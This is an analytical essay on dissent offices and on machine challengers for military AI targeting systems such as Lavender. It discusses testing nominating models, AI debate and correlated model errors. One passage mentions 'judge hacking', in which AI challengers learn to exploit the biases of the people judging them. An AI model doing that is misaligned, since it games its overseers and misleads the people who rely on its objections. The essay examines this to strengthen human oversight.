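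Slow changes are harder to notice. As people switch to new apps and armed groups change their habits, a model that nobody updates gradually becomes less accurate. Treger also fears that future systems will be trained on their own mistakes. If an analyst approves a wrong name after a brief look and the developers add that person to the training data as a confirmed militant, the next version will look for more people like him. Each round makes the error harder to find, because the records increasingly match the model's output.

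Testing may not reveal these faults if the same people design the system and the test. Treger notes that developers can arrange training data and trials so that they "prove" a capability, even without bad intent. When the army checked a sample of Lavender's names, affiliation with Hamas was enough for a name to count as correct, so a rescue worker employed by the Hamas-run government might have passed. The test would then have repeated the model's mistake, and a larger sample would only have made the army more confident in the result.

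### Reviewers inside the units

The Control Department is too small to watch every production floor. Treger proposes a "control network" to carry out reviews and quality checks inside the units. Its trusted reviewers would share working methods, criteria and maps of the main risks, and Aman would give them tools and training. She does not explain who would appoint these reviewers or whether they could publish an objection that their commander disliked.

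The Dutch military intelligence service has already made part of this move. *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* (2026), by the service's devil's advocate, Alexander Claver, describes a small, independent office that the service set up in 2008 to review finished intelligence products. Claver thinks reviewing written assessments is not enough to judge software that analyses vast datasets, and says his office has started to examine data inputs, models and algorithms as well. His account is good evidence that a dissent office can obtain this role, but weak evidence that the office performs it well, since he is describing his own work and gives no example of a fault it found in an algorithm.

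An unsigned post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that a devil's advocate needs unrestricted access to source material, but that this would now give the office more data than it could process without software. The post therefore proposes that devil's advocates in the cyber field concentrate first on "algorithm reviews", which would look for correlations that people have mistaken for causes. Claver has written about devil's advocacy in cyber security and may also be the source of this proposal, so the post may not be independent support.

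Some of the post's advice would be dangerous on a target list. In war, it recommends accepting a greater chance of seeing connections that do not exist in order to miss fewer that do. This makes sense for an office that warns of surprise attacks, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed invasion. For a nominating system, the same advice means lowering the threshold and attacking more people who are not militants. A dissent office that moved from estimates to target lists would have to reverse this priority and worry more about false alarms.

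### Making the institution prove its case

Ben Green (2021), who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, makes a related argument about civilian government. Many policies allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. Green argues that such policies let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. He also told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

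He would make institutional oversight, rather than individual oversight, the main safeguard, in two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human checks it proposes work. The public then reviews these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the public approves them.

If the first stage had applied to Lavender, it would have shifted the burden of proof to the army. Before relying on a 20-second look at each name, the army would have had to test whether officers could catch wrong names in that time. It could have mixed known errors into a set of files and counted how many the officers rejected. The officers described a test of the software but not of their own checks.

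The second stage is harder to transfer, since an army cannot publish its signatures without telling the enemy how to avoid them. A parliamentary committee or a panel of judges with security clearance could take the public's place, but it would hear mostly from the agency that wanted the software. A dissent office could prepare the case against approval.

Green's proposal is not devil's advocacy. He wants agencies to get permission before they start using a system, whereas Treger's reviewers would work alongside the people building and running it. An army could do both, and would need to, because reviewers working before the war cannot examine data that only the war will produce.

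### A worked dissent paper

Any real dissent paper against a nominating system would probably be secret, so this example and its numbers are imaginary.

The officer first writes down the assumption behind the system's ratings as a statement that could prove false, such as "A man who shares a chat group with known militants and often changes phones is probably a fighter in an armed group." If the developers never wrote this assumption down, he has to reconstruct it from the training data, the inputs that most affect the rating, and the threshold, much as the Control Department reconstructs a thesis from meetings and presentations.

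He then looks for a rival explanation, which is that the signature may be detecting contact with fighters. Police officers and rescue workers have such contact through their jobs, and fighters' relatives have it through family. They may also change phones often in wartime, when devices break and people lend each other phones. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants, so this explanation is worth testing.

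To tell the two explanations apart, the officer needs people whose status the service established from evidence the model did not use. He assembles four groups of 200 and checks how many in each the system rates above its threshold.

| Group of 200 people | Number above the threshold if the signature detects fighters | Number above the threshold if it detects contact with fighters |
|---|---|---|
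| Known fighters whom the developers left out of training | 160 | 160 |
| Police and rescue workers who are not fighters | 4 | 60 |
| Relatives of fighters who are not fighters themselves | 4 | 60 |
| Other men of similar age from the same districts | 4 | 4 |

Both explanations predict the same result for known fighters. A developer who only counted the fighters the system found would never discover the problem. Including police, rescue workers and relatives in the test makes it informative.

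Suppose the system puts 54 of the 200 police and rescue workers above the threshold. Chance could not plausibly produce that number if the true rate were 2%. The officer next asks a developer to run the model without the chat-group data. If most of the known fighters stay above the threshold and most of the rescue workers fall below it, the chat-group data was causing the error. If the fighters and rescue workers both stay above it, he looks for another cause, perhaps by retraining the model without the civil defence workers in its training set.

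The developers could reply that some police officers and rescue workers do fight for an armed group. The officer therefore has to choose people whom the service has investigated individually and found not to be fighters, which takes time and may leave him with a smaller group. Fifty people would still be enough in this example, because one explanation would predict one person above the threshold and the other would predict 15.

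The paper ends with a demand that the army stop using the chat-group data in its ratings, correct the labels in the training set and run the test again. Until the system passes, no one may approve a nomination that depends on these two signs without independent evidence that the person is a fighter. Analysts must also re-examine the names already on the list for the same reason. The officer states beforehand what result would make him withdraw the objection, such as fewer than ten people above the threshold in each of the two disputed groups. How many wrong names these measures would remove depends on how much of the list's error is shared.

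The officer does not need to believe the rival explanation to test it, so the exercise can start as assigned devil's advocacy. If the test supports that explanation, he has a measured fault that the developers can reproduce. This is an advantage over a paper on Hamas's intentions for next summer, which the director may be unable to judge until the summer is over.

### A system that keeps changing

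By the time the officer finished his paper, the army might be using a different system. B. said that both the threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative kept changing. Lavender produced at least 37,000 targets within six weeks, according to a Lieber Institute article citing +972 Magazine. At a steady pace, the system would have added more than 12,000 names while two officers spent two weeks on their paper.

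However, some parts of a nominating system change faster than others. A commander can lower the threshold in a minute, but the training data and signatures stay the same until developers rebuild the model. If the chat-group signature detects contact with fighters, it does so at every threshold, although the number of people affected varies with the threshold.

The army can also reuse the test after the officer has finished his paper. Software developers routinely rerun old tests after changing a program to check that nothing has broken. An army could require each new version of a nominating system to pass the test on police, rescue workers and relatives before it proposes anyone for attack. Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza already, so looking up 800 ratings would take little time. Finding the right 800 people would take longer, but an office could do much of that work before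 a war.

The test groups would need regular updating as people died, joined armed groups or changed their habits. Developers might adjust the model until it passed the test without correcting the fault, so the dissent office should keep some of the names secret from them. The office would also need to hear about changes to the system before they took effect, because even a very good test couldn't be relied on if officers could alter settings without telling anyone.

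### Skill, access and independence

Treger and Claver both admit that dissent offices lack technical skill. Treger proposes a Control Department with much broader expertise. Claver says learning to review complex data systems poses "significant new challenges" for his office.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because much of the work in the example requires no advanced mathematics. The officer has to know that rescue workers might share chat groups with militants, find people whose status the service can establish, and compare a few numbers. He does not have to retrace how the model combined hundreds of inputs. He does need a developer for the second run, and some faults, such as training data that contain the answer in a disguised form, would be hard to find without one. An office could hire one or two developers of its own.

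Access to information is likely to be a bigger obstacle than skill. The office would need the training labels, the list of inputs, the ratings and a record of every change to the threshold. A private company may own some of this. If the developers choose what to hand over, they influence which faults the office can find.

Treger's network would help with both problems, since reviewers inside a unit know its software and already work with the data. But they may depend on the unit's commander for their next promotion. One solution would be for the Control Department to choose the tests, have the reviewers run them, and report the results directly to the Director of Military Intelligence. Developers could still regard the reviewers as inspectors. In the Netherlands, when Claver's office began to assess the organisation as well as its products, some departments saw the findings as management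 oversight. He credits steady support from senior leaders with protecting the office.

Aman may not have been well placed to provide that support. In a later Maarachot article on intelligence and the 7 October attack, Tzachi Davidi argues that digital platforms and AI tools increased the directorate's output and pace but weakened its structures of responsibility and control. He says Aman made these changes without adequate correction mechanisms or critical examination. If he is right, trusted reviewers would have joined units where it was already unclear who was responsible for mistakes.

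### A sound system and a wrong name

Even a system that passed every test would nominate some people who were not lawful targets. As the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog notes, any analysis based on statistical probabilities produces false positives. The army would therefore still have to verify each target.

System review can make those individual checks more useful. If a dissent paper has shown that the chat-group signature often matches rescue workers, an analyst who sees it in a file knows to ask where the man works. The army can also give its most experienced analysts the files that rely most on doubtful signatures.

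A good result could persuade commanders to drop the individual checks, as reportedly happened in Gaza. Green's scheme carries a similar risk because it ends with an official approval that an agency can cite whenever someone questions a decision. A dissent office is somewhat safer in this respect because it issues objections but no approvals. Commanders might still take its silence as approval, and a small office would have nothing to say about most of the changes developers made.

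## The view that machines can do the dissenting

Software can read every file on a target list, which a dissent office cannot do. Treger's chapter in Maarachot's history is mostly about the faults of algorithms, but she also expects algorithms to help the people who look for those faults. She writes that they give the Control Department a chance to "level the playing field" with a research division that has far more staff. The department's officers could use the service's own tools to search all the data for anomalies and blind spots, rather than concentrating on the "golden reports" behind an estimate, and build alternative theses from what they find.

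In Treger's plan, a person still writes the thesis. An army could go further by having a second system, a challenger, argue against every nomination and pass only the contested ones to people. It might catch errors like the one in the strike on the school in Minab. US databases still identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility although it was operating as a school, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying it as a school.

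People who are responsible for thousands of targets can easily miss a note. A machine challenger would read the thousandth file as thoroughly as the first, and it has no career to lose by objecting to a senior officer's target. It could also test every name but object to only some, so commanders would have more reason to keep reading its objections.

### Three possible challengers

The simplest challenger is another model that rates the same people using different evidence. If the nominating system learned from the phone records of known militants, the challenger could learn from data on people the service has confirmed are civilians, such as ambulance crews and teachers, and could use employment records or maps. It would flag a nomination when the person closely resembled the civilians. If a man resembles both militants and ambulance drivers, a human needs to decide his case. The data for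 the challenger is hard to find because an intelligence service mostly collects information about its enemies and may know little about anyone else.

A language model could instead read each file and look for an innocent explanation. Suppose a man shares two chat groups with known militants, has changed his phone three times and has moved twice. The model might propose that he is an ambulance driver who uses the groups to coordinate calls and moved because the fighting displaced him. It would then list facts that could distinguish this explanation from the army's, such as whether his phone is at an ambulance station during night shifts, and search the databases for them. The search matters more than the explanation because a fluent model can write an innocent explanation for anyone, including a real militant. The army might therefore count an explanation as an objection only if the search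 found at least one fact supporting it.

In a debate, one model argues that the nomination is right, another argues that it is wrong, and a human judge reads both sides and decides. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An army could screen the whole list with a challenger that takes fewer resources and save debate for the contested names.

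### The arithmetic of a second system

Suppose that 3,700 of 37,000 nominations are wrong, the error rate that the army's own sample of Lavender's output suggested. If the challenger contests 80% of the wrong names and 10% of the correct ones, people have 6,290 cases to check and 740 errors go uncontested. The 80% and 10% are assumptions, since nobody has published measurements for such a system.

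| Assumed challenger | Wrong names contested | Correct names contested | Cases for people to check | Wrong names uncontested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests 80% of wrong names and 10% of correct ones | 2,960 | 3,330 | 6,290 | 740 |
| Shares the first system's blind spots: 30% and 10% | 1,110 | 3,330 | 4,440 | 2,590 |
| Stricter threshold for objecting: 50% and 2% | 1,850 | 666 | 2,516 | 1,850 |

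In the first case, 47% of the contested names are wrong, compared with 10% of the whole list, so almost half of the objections a commander reads are justified. If the army had picked 6,290 names at random instead, it would have found only about 629 errors.

The second case is worse than it would look to the army. The catch rate would fall from 80% to 30% if five out of every eight wrong names came from a blind spot that the two systems shared completely. People would then have fewer cases to check, so an army that judged challengers by how little checking they created would prefer the worse one. About 8% of the uncontested names would be wrong, barely better than the original list, but officers might trust them more because two systems had agreed.

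Even the weaker challenger finds 1,110 errors, two and a half times as many as a random sample of the same size would. The challenger's value depends on whether people act on its objections and on how many of the first system's errors it shares.

### Machine devil's advocates in groups

Recent experiments suggest that a language model can improve group decisions even when it does not know the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Some facts were available to everyone and others to only one member, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, a model summarised the chat, encouraged quiet members to contribute and proposed an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. All three members chose the correct candidate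 in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (32.6%), compared with 26 of the 46 groups where it wrote to members privately (56.5%) and the same number where it addressed the whole group.

The experiment cannot show how much of this improvement came from the devil's advocacy, because the model also summarised and encouraged. A group counted as correct only if its members were unanimous, and the model made groups more likely to agree unanimously, whether rightly or wrongly, which may explain part of the gain. The members also had all the necessary facts between them, whereas analysts may have none that would clear a wrongly nominated man.

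One part of the design would transfer well. The system scored each possible intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it was likely to help, and sent a message only if the score exceeded 70. A challenger could likewise draft an objection to every nomination but show people only the strongest.

Unlike these groups of strangers, a targeting cell has ranks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When a model regularly posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. These results are about how people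 experienced the discussion and do not show that the groups made better decisions.

An earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), gives a reason for caution. One junior participant liked no longer being the only dissenter, but participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior wondered whether it was worth the effort. The study suggests that too much criticism could overload people until they stop using the system. In the example above, letting the challenger contest 30% of the correct names would add 6,660 unjustified objections to the queue.

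### Debate before a judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead questioned a single model arguing for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

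This is encouraging for debate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. With about 100 people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

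*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser did not help. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for human judges. An army might conclude that it could replace the human judge as well.

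The newer results are evidence against using machines to dissent. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models that Carro and colleagues tested without giving them a prior belief showed no significant change. These judges were weaker than the debaters. An army could use a stronger judge, but it would have to test that judge on target files first.

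With a target list, unlike in these debates, the first system has already given its answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied an arrangement closer to this, in which a critic challenges a proposed answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. It also cites research on four games in which debate was the most successful method for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. An army that upgraded its nominating system would therefore need to retest the challenger and the judge.

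### Models that make the same mistakes

A challenger bought from a different company may still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual figure for human forecasters, although that range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is inevitable for both people and machines, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

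*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An army that bought the two best models available might therefore get less independence than it expected.

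These percentages do not translate directly into a catch rate, because a nomination has only two possible answers and two systems that are both wrong about it always agree. The army needs to know how often the challenger is wrong when the first system is wrong, which it could find out only by testing both on the same known errors.

Another of their tests is closer to rating people from intelligence files. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers measured how far each rating differed from a human's. Between models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Human ratings of résumés are debatable, so this shows that the models tended to disagree with people in similar ways, but doesn't prove that the models were wrong.

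Lavender's reported method is quite different from a language model's, so a language model used to challenge its targets might share fewer of its faults. This advantage disappears if both systems use the same bad data. A challenger that consulted only the military database would also have identified the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility, whatever model it used.

The analyst may also share the challenger's blind spots. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI may push analysts towards "the most common or mainstream interpretations" at the expense of dissent. Keenan, a Times of Israel blogger, reports that the CIA plans AI assistants that will help draft judgements and test conclusions. If the same model does both, a fault in its training could affect the draft and the test.

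### What the US military has tried

The nearest military example is Maven. After the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to it, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

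This automated challenge is not independent, because the platform that helps assess the targets now also helps find fault with them. It also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst could clear up an anomaly for one strike and find the same outdated record the next day. The account includes no figures for how many errors the new checks catch.

Outside information would make a challenger more independent. The Decoder describes a suggestion to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to people. This is easy for buildings and could work well, since schools often appear on public maps. It would be much less useful when the target is a person, because no public map shows who belongs to an armed group.

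According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, American reviewers currently look over targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. The software therefore checks only targets that people already doubt, instead of flagging targets for people to review. Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab. If the software had compared images of every target, nobody would have needed to notice the anomaly first.

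A machine challenger also works only if it is switched on. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that AI targeting platforms already include functions that flag old data and prompt further checks, but whether they do so depends on the settings military planners choose. If planners in a hurry can turn off the warning about old data, they can presumably turn off a challenger too.

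### An opponent with nothing at stake

An officer who believes a man is innocent may keep looking for evidence after his commander dismisses the first objection. He can appeal to someone more senior or later testify at an inquiry. A model generates arguments for whichever side it is instructed to take, and it stops when the exchange ends.

Some evidence suggests that models also give up correct positions too easily. Carro and colleagues had panels of three identical models discuss a debate, after giving some of them a true general belief and others a false one. Models with the true belief that were in the minority abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, whereas those with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%. The difference in the panels of identical models could be due to chance, but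 it is a good reason not to let a challenger and a nominating system settle their disagreement privately. The army could record the first objection and require a named officer to answer it in writing before anyone approves the target.

Such a record would partly make up for the machine's lack of conviction, because investigators could later see what the challenger found and who overruled it.

Developers could also try to give the challenger an incentive by training it on the results of its objections. After a strike, however, the army may never learn who the dead man was. Training would then depend on whether analysts had accepted each objection, which would reward the challenger for being persuasive. Carro and colleagues discuss a related danger, "judge hacking", in which AI systems learn to exploit the biases of the people judging them. A challenger that learned to raise objections analysts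 find easy to believe would do little to protect a man whose innocence seems unlikely.

### A shorter queue

If each contested name needs a two-hour check, the 6,290 cases in the first example would take 12,580 hours, or a little over six analyst-years, compared with 37 for the whole list. On a day with 1,000 nominations, the challenger would contest 170, which would need 43 analysts instead of 250. A dissent office with ten officers could still check only 40 of them.

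Debate could shorten the checks. The exchanges that Carro and colleagues used had at most 600 words, which takes about three minutes to read, so three judges could each read a debate on every contested name in under 1,000 hours combined. But if their combined accuracy were no better than the 65.3% in the experiment, they would approve about 1,030 of the 2,960 wrong names that the challenger had caught. It would be safer to use debate to sort the queue. The human judges in the experiment were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, so analysts could spend more time on the cases that left judges unsure.

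The analysts checking the queue also know that the first system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who were shown the output of an AI that was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and found that giving them meaningful help was not straightforward. In the example, slightly more than half of the contested names are correct, and an analyst who has just rejected several objections may look less carefully at the next one. The army could mix in some uncontested names and hide from analysts which ones the challenger had contested.

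The names the challenger does not contest cannot go to the pilots unchecked, because 740 of them are wrong and the duty to verify still applies. A commander who wants fewer objections could also raise the challenger's threshold, as in the third row of the table. This would cut the queue from 6,290 to 2,516 but raise the number of uncontested errors from 740 to 1,850. As with a cap on nominations, someone outside the targeting staff would have to control the threshold.

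## Whether dissent offices worked on a few estimates a year

If organised dissent fails because there is too much to challenge, the Control Department should have done well when it had only a few large estimates to review. Maarachot's history of the department describes four cases from those years. Former members supplied most of them and warn that each is one side's testimony. They also chose the cases from a record of many dozens of papers a year, so the cases cannot show how often the department was right. They are better evidence of how the rest of the army responded to the department's objections.

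### The withdrawal from Lebanon

In 1998 Israeli troops still occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, regularly killed them. Aman estimated that if Israel left without Syria's agreement, the attacks would increase and move into Israel itself. That March Colonel Shmuel Even, head of the Control Department, published a formal paper arguing that leaving would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for some years. He reasoned that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon all wanted the Israelis out and would not risk bringing them back, that the Shia of the south wanted to rebuild, and that Syria wanted to lose its reputation in Washington as a sponsor of terrorism.

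In May 1999, Even published a second paper. His successor, Shlomo Kashi, published several more in the first half of 2000. Aman's leaders discussed Even's papers in a series of meetings and rejected them. An officer in the Research Division who wrote her own counter-paper also got a proper hearing, but her paper was also rejected. By mid-May 2000, the department's latest paper drew no response.

Israel withdrew later that month anyway. Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999, had decided to leave by July 2000 with or without a Syrian agreement. Former members of the department say that people in his office read its papers closely and that the papers helped him in his discussions. Since he had already decided, he probably used them more to argue for withdrawal than to choose it.

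Attacks along the border did fall, and a former head of the Research Division, Yossi Baidatz, considers this the department's greatest success. The second of Even's forecasts, that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border, held up less well than his first. Hezbollah carried out an abduction there in October 2000 and concentrated most of its later attacks on one disputed sector. The two heads of the department both expected less violence, but for conflicting reasons. Even believed that Hezbollah wanted the withdrawal, while Kashi believed that it did not, because it would then lose its claim to be Lebanon's defender. The fall in attacks therefore does not show which of them understood Hezbollah.

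Kashi later admitted that he was much better at analysis than at persuasion. He reasoned from interests and had no intelligence to confirm his case, and his opponents often used this against him.

### A letter about a missile

Kashi did have intelligence to support his next important objection. In April 2003 he was teaching deductive reasoning to naval intelligence officers, who chose as an example whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli ships. The accepted answer was that it had nothing good enough, since nobody knew of any reports that it did. Kashi asked whether Iran made coastal missiles, whether it would refuse them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. Iran did make them, and it had already given Hezbollah rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. The officers laughed at the idea that Hezbollah would turn the missiles down.

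Kashi searched the databases and found several reports of coastal missiles in Hezbollah's hands, some of which pointed to a long-range type called the C-802. He wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers the next day and got no answer. They had drafted a reply but never sent it. In it, they wrote that they knew of the reports but saw no logic in Iran giving such an advanced missile to a terrorist organisation. Kashi put the question in a file of unsolved problems, which he reread every month for three years. He found nothing new and did not write to the navy again.

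On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 anti-ship missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four people on board. That morning, the head of naval intelligence had asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships, and most of them had said no.

The navy's inquiry team partly blamed a lack of intelligence warning. Nobody asked Kashi to give evidence, and he heard by chance that the chief of staff was about to review the findings. He asked to attend, described his letter, and the chief of staff accepted his point. The navy then had to redo the intelligence part of the inquiry.

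Former members of the department conclude that it should have taken more responsibility for what happened to its warning. That is fair, since it had three years to follow up on one letter. However, Kashi had no authority outside Aman, so he could only have asked the navy again to respond to the warning, which was about a page long.

### The reactor that the department missed

The department failed to spot the nuclear reactor Syria was building near Deir ez-Zor. A nuclear analyst in the Research Division, whom Maarachot calls Major Y., first raised the possibility in writing in January 2006. He feared his colleagues would ridicule him, so he called the paper a basis for brainstorming and included the rival theory that Syria had no military nuclear programme. He also put "outside the box" in the title so readers would take it as something like a devil's advocate's exercise.

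Y. recommended searching the area for suspicious buildings near the river, and within months imagery analysts had picked out the right one. His colleagues in the section responsible for Syria mocked the theory in a presentation, asking whether it had all been a dream. The Control Department did little better, judging in November 2006 that Syria was secretly researching technologies with nuclear uses but was still at an early stage. By early 2007 analysts understood that the Syrians were close to finishing the reactor, and Israel bombed it that September.

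This is the best case for blaming workload. As the former members point out, a small office that has to follow many subjects cannot match specialists who have studied one of them for years. But a shorter list of subjects would have helped only if it had included Syria's nuclear programme, which Israeli intelligence gave low priority at the time.

The story also shows a use for devil's advocacy that has little to do with an office. Y. half believed his theory, and presenting it as an exercise let him circulate it without risking his reputation.

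### Egypt and Syria, 2010 to 2011

In August 2010 the department wrote a formal counter-paper on Egypt at the request of the head of Aman. The Research Division expected power to pass smoothly from President Hosni Mubarak to someone else at the top of his regime. The department argued that the security establishment opposed a family succession, and expected suppressed public anger to break out around the time of Mubarak's death, which would give the generals a chance to take over.

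A rule Aman adopted in 2008 required the Research Division to answer every such paper in writing and to debate it with the department, with either the head of Aman or the head of the division chairing. The department wrote only a few of these papers a year. The department asked for a response on Egypt, but the division distributed no answer and the debate did not take place.

The officer in charge of the division's work on Egypt invited the department to speak to his analysts on 17 January 2011. The analysts asked what the speakers personally expected. The speakers replied that an orderly succession was likely, as the analysts believed, but that mass protest was a greater danger than the analysts thought. This told the analysts that the department did not believe its own main scenario. The uprising began eight days later and brought Mubarak down in February. The department had been right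 about the anger but had misjudged what would set it off.

From March 2011, the department consistently argued in a series of papers that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would survive the revolt against him. In June, the Research Division judged that he was more likely to fall. A year later, the division replaced this forecast with five scenarios, without probabilities. Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The former members concede that they may have predicted his survival for the wrong reasons, because Russia and Iran intervened to save him.

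### Four warnings in seven days

The department's most important warning came shortly before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, the head of the department challenged the view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He made this argument in notes of 21 and 26 September, which went to decision makers throughout the army and the government, and repeated it at an annual intelligence assessment on the 26th and in front of the head of Aman the next day.

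This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress his own foresight. But he gives dates and names the meetings, so an inquiry could easily check his story. His account also conflicts with Kuperwasser's claim in *"הסערה המושלמת" שהביאה לכישלון המודיעין ב־7 באוקטובר* ("The 'Perfect Storm' That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October") that nobody knows whether the department published a different view of Hamas's intentions. Kuperwasser adds that if the department did dissent, it influenced no one.

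The warning also had weaknesses. In the published extracts, the officer argues from regional politics and predicts a confrontation, which need not mean an invasion of Israeli towns. The evidence for an invasion was elsewhere in the system. According to Kuperwasser, Israeli intelligence had held Hamas's attack plan since 2022, and Hamas rehearsed the whole operation on 12 September 2023. If the notes did not connect the politics to the plan, they had the same fault as Kashi's papers on Lebanon, which offered only reasoning as grounds for abandoning an estimate.

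All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* reports that the department had only two officers on the day of the attack. Their authority within Aman covered only the Research Division's assessments. The army has since enlarged the department. Two people are very few even for a handful of estimates a year, and with more staff they might have found the plan and the exercise. They still got their argument to the right readers four times in a week.

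Kuperwasser cites reports that two weeks before the attack, the general in charge of Israel's Southern Command asked Aman to re-examine its view of Hamas. Aman gave the job to the head of Palestinian affairs in the Research Division, who was responsible for the existing estimate and saw no reason to change it.

Kuperwasser praised the office in 2007, but he now says it lost influence over the years. He thinks the main reason is that people knew the office did not necessarily believe the opposing views it presented. The presentation on Egypt fits this explanation well, but the 2023 warnings fit it less well because the officer called the argument his central claim and seems to have meant it. Readers used to assigned opposition may not have noticed the difference.

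### The American attempt

American intelligence also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and William Colby, the new CIA director, wanted an automatic challenge to whatever analysts agreed on. In January 1974 one of his staff tried out the role of devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. By November the staff had finished a study of how to make the arrangement permanent.

The study drew mainly on interviews with current and former managers, most of whom disliked the idea. Some feared that a person playing a role would take increasingly extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion when the analysts had no reason to think it correct. Many felt that analysts and their supervisors should question each other's drafts anyway. The study listed options ranging from an occasional consultant to a large new office, and noted that managers generally preferred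 the ones least likely to make a difference.

George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of national estimates, responded with a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise under which a senior officer would normally act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do great damage if mistaken. No record of a decision by Colby has come to light.

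Wilson's version would have applied to only a few papers, so caseload does not explain this outcome. The people who produced the estimates did not want a permanent opponent, and nobody overruled them.

The idea came back in other forms. From 1977 a small Senior Review Panel of distinguished outsiders criticised important papers, and in 1982 it recommended trying devil's advocacy on one or two subjects. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a group that writes deliberately unconventional papers. These papers are meant to provoke thought and carry no authority as assessments, which probably made the group easier for analysts to accept. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post, and in 2004 Congress wrote alternative analysis into law.

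### Ritual and sincerity

The political scientist Richard Betts gave the classic argument against a standing dissenter in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He expected the role to become a ritual. Colleagues would know that the advocate was objecting because it was his job, so they would hear him out and carry on as before. Betts also argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, analysts made the decisive mistakes less often than the leaders who read their work. If he is right, an office that improves the analysis addresses the smaller part of the problem.

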